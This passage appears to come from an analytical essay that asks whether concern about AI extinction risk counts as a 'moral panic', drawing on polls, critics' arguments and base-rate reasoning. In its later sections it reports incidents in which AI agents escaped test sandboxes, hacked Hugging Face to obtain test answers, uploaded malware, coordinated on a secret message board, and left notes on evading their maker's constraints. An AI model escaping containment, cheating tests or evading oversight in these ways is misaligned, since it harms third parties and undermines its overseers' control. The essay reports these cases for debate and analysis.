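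Andreessen gave the marketing claim unexpected support in 2023, when he suggested that builders of AI who warn about it are dramatising the importance of their own work, and that other campaigners stand to profit from regulation. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, takes the opposite view. He thinks Amodei and Altman have encouraged a panic about their own product, and proposes them to Harvard Business School as a case study in how not to sell a product.

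Polls of the public support Hammer on this point. An NBC News poll in March found that 26 per cent of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46 per cent negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a September poll for *Politico* in which about half of Americans thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. But Luccioni and LaCroix are thinking mainly of investors and governments, and a poll of the public cannot show whether warnings of catastrophe impress either group.

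Hammer offers much less on the danger itself. He calls the fear a "baseless moral panic", likens it to the Salem witch trials and the COVID-19 lockdowns, and praises President Trump for dismissing it as a hoax. He grants that some concerns are valid, such as a chatbot telling a troubled girl how to harm herself. But he never discusses whether AI could escape human control, and his main argument is that the internet needs data centres. As evidence of a "sea change" in opinion, he compares a December 2025 poll about data centres with the *Politico* poll about the destruction of humanity, though the two polls measured different things. Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers. Someone who thought the dangers were grave could also hold this view, because it concerns how to respond to them.

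The education consultant José Picardo uses the term more cautiously. In *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (2026), he compares the reaction to AI in British schools with Cohen's model and finds rules that the evidence does not yet support. He also says that nobody yet knows how large the harm is. His use of the label is close to purely descriptive, because he examines how alarmed institutions behave and leaves open whether the alarm is warranted.

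### How far AI concern fits the other criteria

Besides disproportionality, Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic are concern, hostility, consensus and volatility. Garland adds that the fear must be a moral one.

Polls show widespread concern. Hammer's figure of 63 per cent comes from the *Politico* poll, which Public First conducted online among 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune, 17 per cent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Moderate was therefore the most common of these three answers, though 37 per cent put the risk higher. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though Americans worried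 much more about people using AI to harm others.

Public concern about AI risk may not run very deep. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. It found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Most of those who expected extinction therefore ranked other problems higher, which would be unusual in a panic. Some of this may have changed after the executives' warnings in September.

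Hostility is harder to judge because the folk devil is hard to find. Picardo calls it a panic without a face. Many people dislike AI, as the NBC figures show, and a few have acted on it. Luccioni and LaCroix mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandals who attacked a research institute in Montreal. But software cannot be a folk devil, because it is not a type of person. The obvious human candidates are the executives who build it, but Cohen thought a successful panic needed a weak enemy with little access to the media, and these executives are rich, well connected and constantly in the news. Andreessen's own description of people worried about extinction may be the harshest of any group in this debate. He calls them an apocalypse cult and introduces the comparison by mentioning the Manson Family.

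Consensus exists among the public, at least about the threat. In the *Politico* poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans hold that view, and that about eight in ten think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

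The checklist also requires agreement on who is to blame, and none of these surveys shows it. Authorities almost all agreed about mugging, but the American president has called the fear of AI a hoax.

On volatility, worry about AI did ease for a while. Gallup's survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026 (Gallup 2026). Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 think so. The question covers every kind of harm, so it is only a rough guide to the fear of extinction. A moral panic can return after dying down, so the fall and rise in worry do not rule one out. They do count against the tech panic cycle, in which fear should subside as a technology becomes familiar, because opinion soured as AI spread through businesses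 and classrooms.

Whether concern about AI is moral depends on which part of it one considers. The fear of losing control of a machine and dying as a result is about physical danger, like the mad cow scare, which Cohen excluded from moral panics for that reason. Tegmark's version of this fear involves no wickedness. Other worries about AI are closer to morality. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 64.4 per cent of Americans agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. But 49.5 per cent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and only 39.7 per cent thought its use in science and technology would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

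Cohen acknowledged that a technical risk becomes a moral matter once people treat taking the risk as an offence, and some people now talk about AI companies this way. A science teacher in Utah complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting the companies "do whatever they want". Critics of the alarm have also shifted the argument from the hazard to the character of the people who warn about it, as in Cohen's example of Prozac. Andreessen described AI safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers", and Luccioni and LaCroix treated the executives' warnings as a sales technique.

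## Does calling AI risk a moral panic beg the question?

Picardo could describe how schools were behaving without knowing how much harm AI does. Most critics who use the label want to conclude something stronger, that people are too worried. Written out in full, their argument has three steps:

1. Concern about AI risk is a moral panic.
2. Moral panics are out of proportion to the threat.
3. So concern about AI risk is out of proportion to the threat.

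The conclusion follows from the premises, and step 2 is true by definition for anyone who follows Hall and colleagues or Goode and Ben-Yehuda. But under their definitions a concern is a moral panic only if it is disproportionate, so a critic has to show that AI concern is disproportionate before asserting step 1. That is step 3, so the critic is assuming the conclusion unless they have already established it some other way, in which case they don't need the argument.

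Arguments of this form are harmless when nobody disputes the conclusion. "He is a bachelor, so he is unmarried" is a valid inference, but it will not persuade someone who believes he is married.

### Two uses of the label

Someone who uses the label descriptively can establish step 1 without arguing in a circle. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) explains how a fear spread, and the explanation doesn't depend on whether the fear was justified. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Other researchers had quit over safety before, but few people outside the field had noticed. Lambert thinks news of this resignation spread further because events earlier in the year had made the public more willing to listen, and because fear sells. If "moral panic" meant only a burst of alarm that spreads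 in this way, the alarm of September 2026 might well qualify. But then step 2 would no longer be true by definition, because alarm about a real danger can spread in the same way.

The descriptive use of "moral panic" doesn't beg the question, because it leaves open whether the concern is warranted. The evaluative use implies that the concern is unwarranted, which requires separate evidence about the risk. An argument can easily shift from the first use to the second. Suppose a columnist lists lurid headlines, frightened ministers and proposals for emergency powers, and readers agree that this looks like a moral panic. The columnist then says that legislators should never give in to a panic. The readers agreed to a description of how people were behaving, but the advice makes sense only if those people are overreacting.

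Luccioni and LaCroix come close to this. They describe a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms", which is the evaluative sense. As an example, they cite research on chatbots that people use as friends or partners, which found that early fears of social isolation were often exaggerated. They then apply the term to the fear of catastrophe, mainly because of how the alarm spreads and who spreads it. But findings about chatbot companions are not evidence about loss of control, and Luccioni and LaCroix themselves warn that claims about one AI system may not hold for another.

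### What the best-known replies say

In June 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Andreessen in an essay, *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. Patel agreed with much of what Andreessen had written, but complained that Andreessen offered aphorisms instead of engaging with the worry that people might fail to control AI as it reached human level and beyond. He was accusing Andreessen of omitting an argument, which is related to accusing him of circularity but not the same.

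Scott Alexander criticized the argument from past scares on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2024, after an online thread compared the fear of AI to old fears about coffee. He parodied the reasoning as claiming that AI is a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut were fish. He then considered a better version, in which the coffee story might be a reminder of the many other times people worried about nothing, but replied that people have also worried too little, for example about tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin. He argued that anyone who relies on the false alarms must first show that moral panics are "more common than ostrich-head-burying", and he doubted that anyone had.

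This is an objection about base rates, and Alexander does not accuse anyone of begging the question. He writes of "moral panics proving true", which would be a contradiction under the 1978 definition but makes sense if the term is descriptive. He also admits that his own side argues this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it does not show that they are wrong about AI.

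### How much the look of a panic can tell us

Critics could avoid circularity by treating the visible features of a panic, such as lurid coverage and demands for sweeping controls, as evidence that an alarm is false. They could not include disproportionality among these features, since that is what they are trying to show. The evidence would be weaker the more often true alarms have the same features.

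Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that 90 per cent of false alarms and 60 per cent of true ones have panic-like features. An observer who expects 10 alarms in every 100 to be true should then expect 6 true alarms and 81 false ones to show the features. Only 6 of those 87 are true, so seeing the features lowers the probability that an alarm is true from 10 per cent to about 7. An observer who starts at 50 per cent should expect 30 true alarms and 45 false ones to show them, and so ends at 40 per cent. The two still disagree, mostly because their initial estimates differed, and Alexander's question about base rates concerns those estimates.

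The features would matter much more if true alarms rarely had them. If only 10 per cent of true alarms did, the second observer's estimate would drop from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. But some true alarms have looked very much like panics. The early alarm about AIDS was full of moral condemnation, and AIDS went on to kill tens of millions of people.

Even a 7 per cent chance would be very high if the alarm were about human extinction. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while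 its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. As a very crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests roughly the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights.

One objection is that this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His case therefore depends on expert estimates, which the critics dispute. The principle also doesn't settle how to respond to a risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction might justify research and inspections without justifying Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb a rogue data centre. So a critic could accept that the danger deserves serious attention and still call some of the reaction excessive.

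### The critics' answers

Critics can reply that they have argued separately that the danger is small and that "moral panic" only sums up their conclusion, in which case the label would not be circular. In his essay for a16z, Andreessen concedes that it is not enough to identify the people raising the alarm and "impugn their motives". His argument about the danger itself is that AI "doesn't want" anything because it is not alive. But a machine does not have to be alive to pursue a target by harmful means. A chess program, for example, has no desires and will still take its opponent's queen. So even if Andreessen is right that AI doesn't want anything, it could still be dangerous.

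Luccioni and LaCroix argue that "AI" does not refer to any one thing, because people use the word for methods, individual models, applications, infrastructure and imagined future systems, and no accepted definition fits them all. This is a fair objection to slogans about what "AI" will do. But "chemical" covers both table salt and nerve gas, and the breadth of the word doesn't make nerve gas safe. People who fear loss of control can say which systems they mean, such as agents that plan and act on computer networks without supervision. Luccioni and LaCroix also say that superintelligence does not exist and may never exist. That does bear on the risk, but supporting it requires an argument about where the technology is heading, and the vagueness of the word "AI" doesn't provide one.

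Other critics mean only that AI risk gets too much attention compared with the harm AI already does, which is Cohen's second kind of exaggeration. Kayser-Bril (2026) says in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that officials in Washington and Brussels used to mean proven harms when they spoke of AI risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning of extinction and praised voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

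Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

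The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe. The one exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment showed no such drop.

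This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is less relevant to Kayser-Bril's claim, which concerns officials. A parliament has limited time, so attention to extinction could displace other issues there even if survey respondents can worry more about everything at once. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of coverage. But the sequence of events he describes is weak evidence too, because companies lobby against costly rules whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

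The claim that AI risk gets too large a share of attention also depends on the size of the risk, because the share it should get depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is.

### Why motives do not settle it

Kayser-Bril, Luccioni and LaCroix also point out that AI companies gain from the alarm. Anyone's motives matter when their word is the only evidence. A burglar-alarm salesman who reports break-ins on the street has an obvious reason to exaggerate, but police records will show whether he is right. Price thinks people deciding about a risk should ignore attacks on the character of those who warn of it, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice.

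The marketing explanation is also a poor fit for some of the people giving the warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Ball reports both cases in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, but objects to the assumption that the people who build a technology must know best what it will do. He says the "real counter-argument" is about framing rather than probabilities. He is right that knowing how to build AI models doesn't make someone good at predicting the end of the world. But a critic cannot show that the fear is disproportionate without addressing the probabilities.

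### Evidence about the danger in late 2026

Expert opinion gives the concern some support. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey, conducted before ChatGPT, in which the median machine-learning researcher saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. More recently, the journalist Peter Hall reported in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. These figures are judgements that cannot be checked against a record of past extinctions, and Price notes that leading scientists are on both sides. Still, when Cohen checked the seaside panic, the people with the best information, such as the local councils, had figures that contradicted the alarm, whereas some of the best-informed people on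 AI share the alarm.

Evidence also comes from how AI systems behave. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of computer code, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

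The same assessment contains reassuring evidence. The models kept to their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond these or tried to evade oversight. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic was cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. The incidents show that a developer can misjudge how its models will behave, which is part of what people fear about losing control, but they do not show a model seeking power for itself.

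People can draw opposite lessons from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its models were taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. They found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them.

Many safety researchers saw this as a warning about AI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that nobody had intended the attack and it had caused real harm. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called it the clearest warning shot so far. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, described it as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers had not intended.

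Others saw the incident as OpenAI's failure to secure its own test. Lawfare observed that OpenAI had emphasized the power of its models rather than its negligence, so its apology also served as an advertisement. This view gained support in August, when Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had not known about the breach until a week after it happened. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been "security incidents", and that better security might be the more achievable place to start.

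An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* accepted both readings, which seems right. Poor security at OpenAI explains how the models got out and why Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, had to stop them, but not why they looked for a way out or why, as Fortune also reported, the agents coordinated the attack on a secret message board. However, OpenAI said that all the evidence pointed to a narrow fixation on the test, and cheating on a test falls far short of taking over the world. The incident would probably make someone who already thought extinction likely more worried, while someone who thought it absurd could reasonably ask for better security.

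### Calling sceptics deniers

People who worry about AI can make the same mistake in reverse. Saying that sceptics about AI risk are in denial, in Cohen's sense, assumes that the risk is real, just as calling concern about AI a moral panic, in the evaluative sense, assumes that the concern is exaggerated. A sceptic who has studied the evidence and found it weak may be wrong, but showing this requires evidence about AI rather than a diagnosis of the sceptic.

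Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* uses the label "denialism" in its headline but also offers evidence. It quotes a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's internal constraints. A sceptic can question that evidence by asking who saw the notes, what the agent's task was and whether any later model acted on them, but the label is harder to answer because any disagreement can look like more denial.
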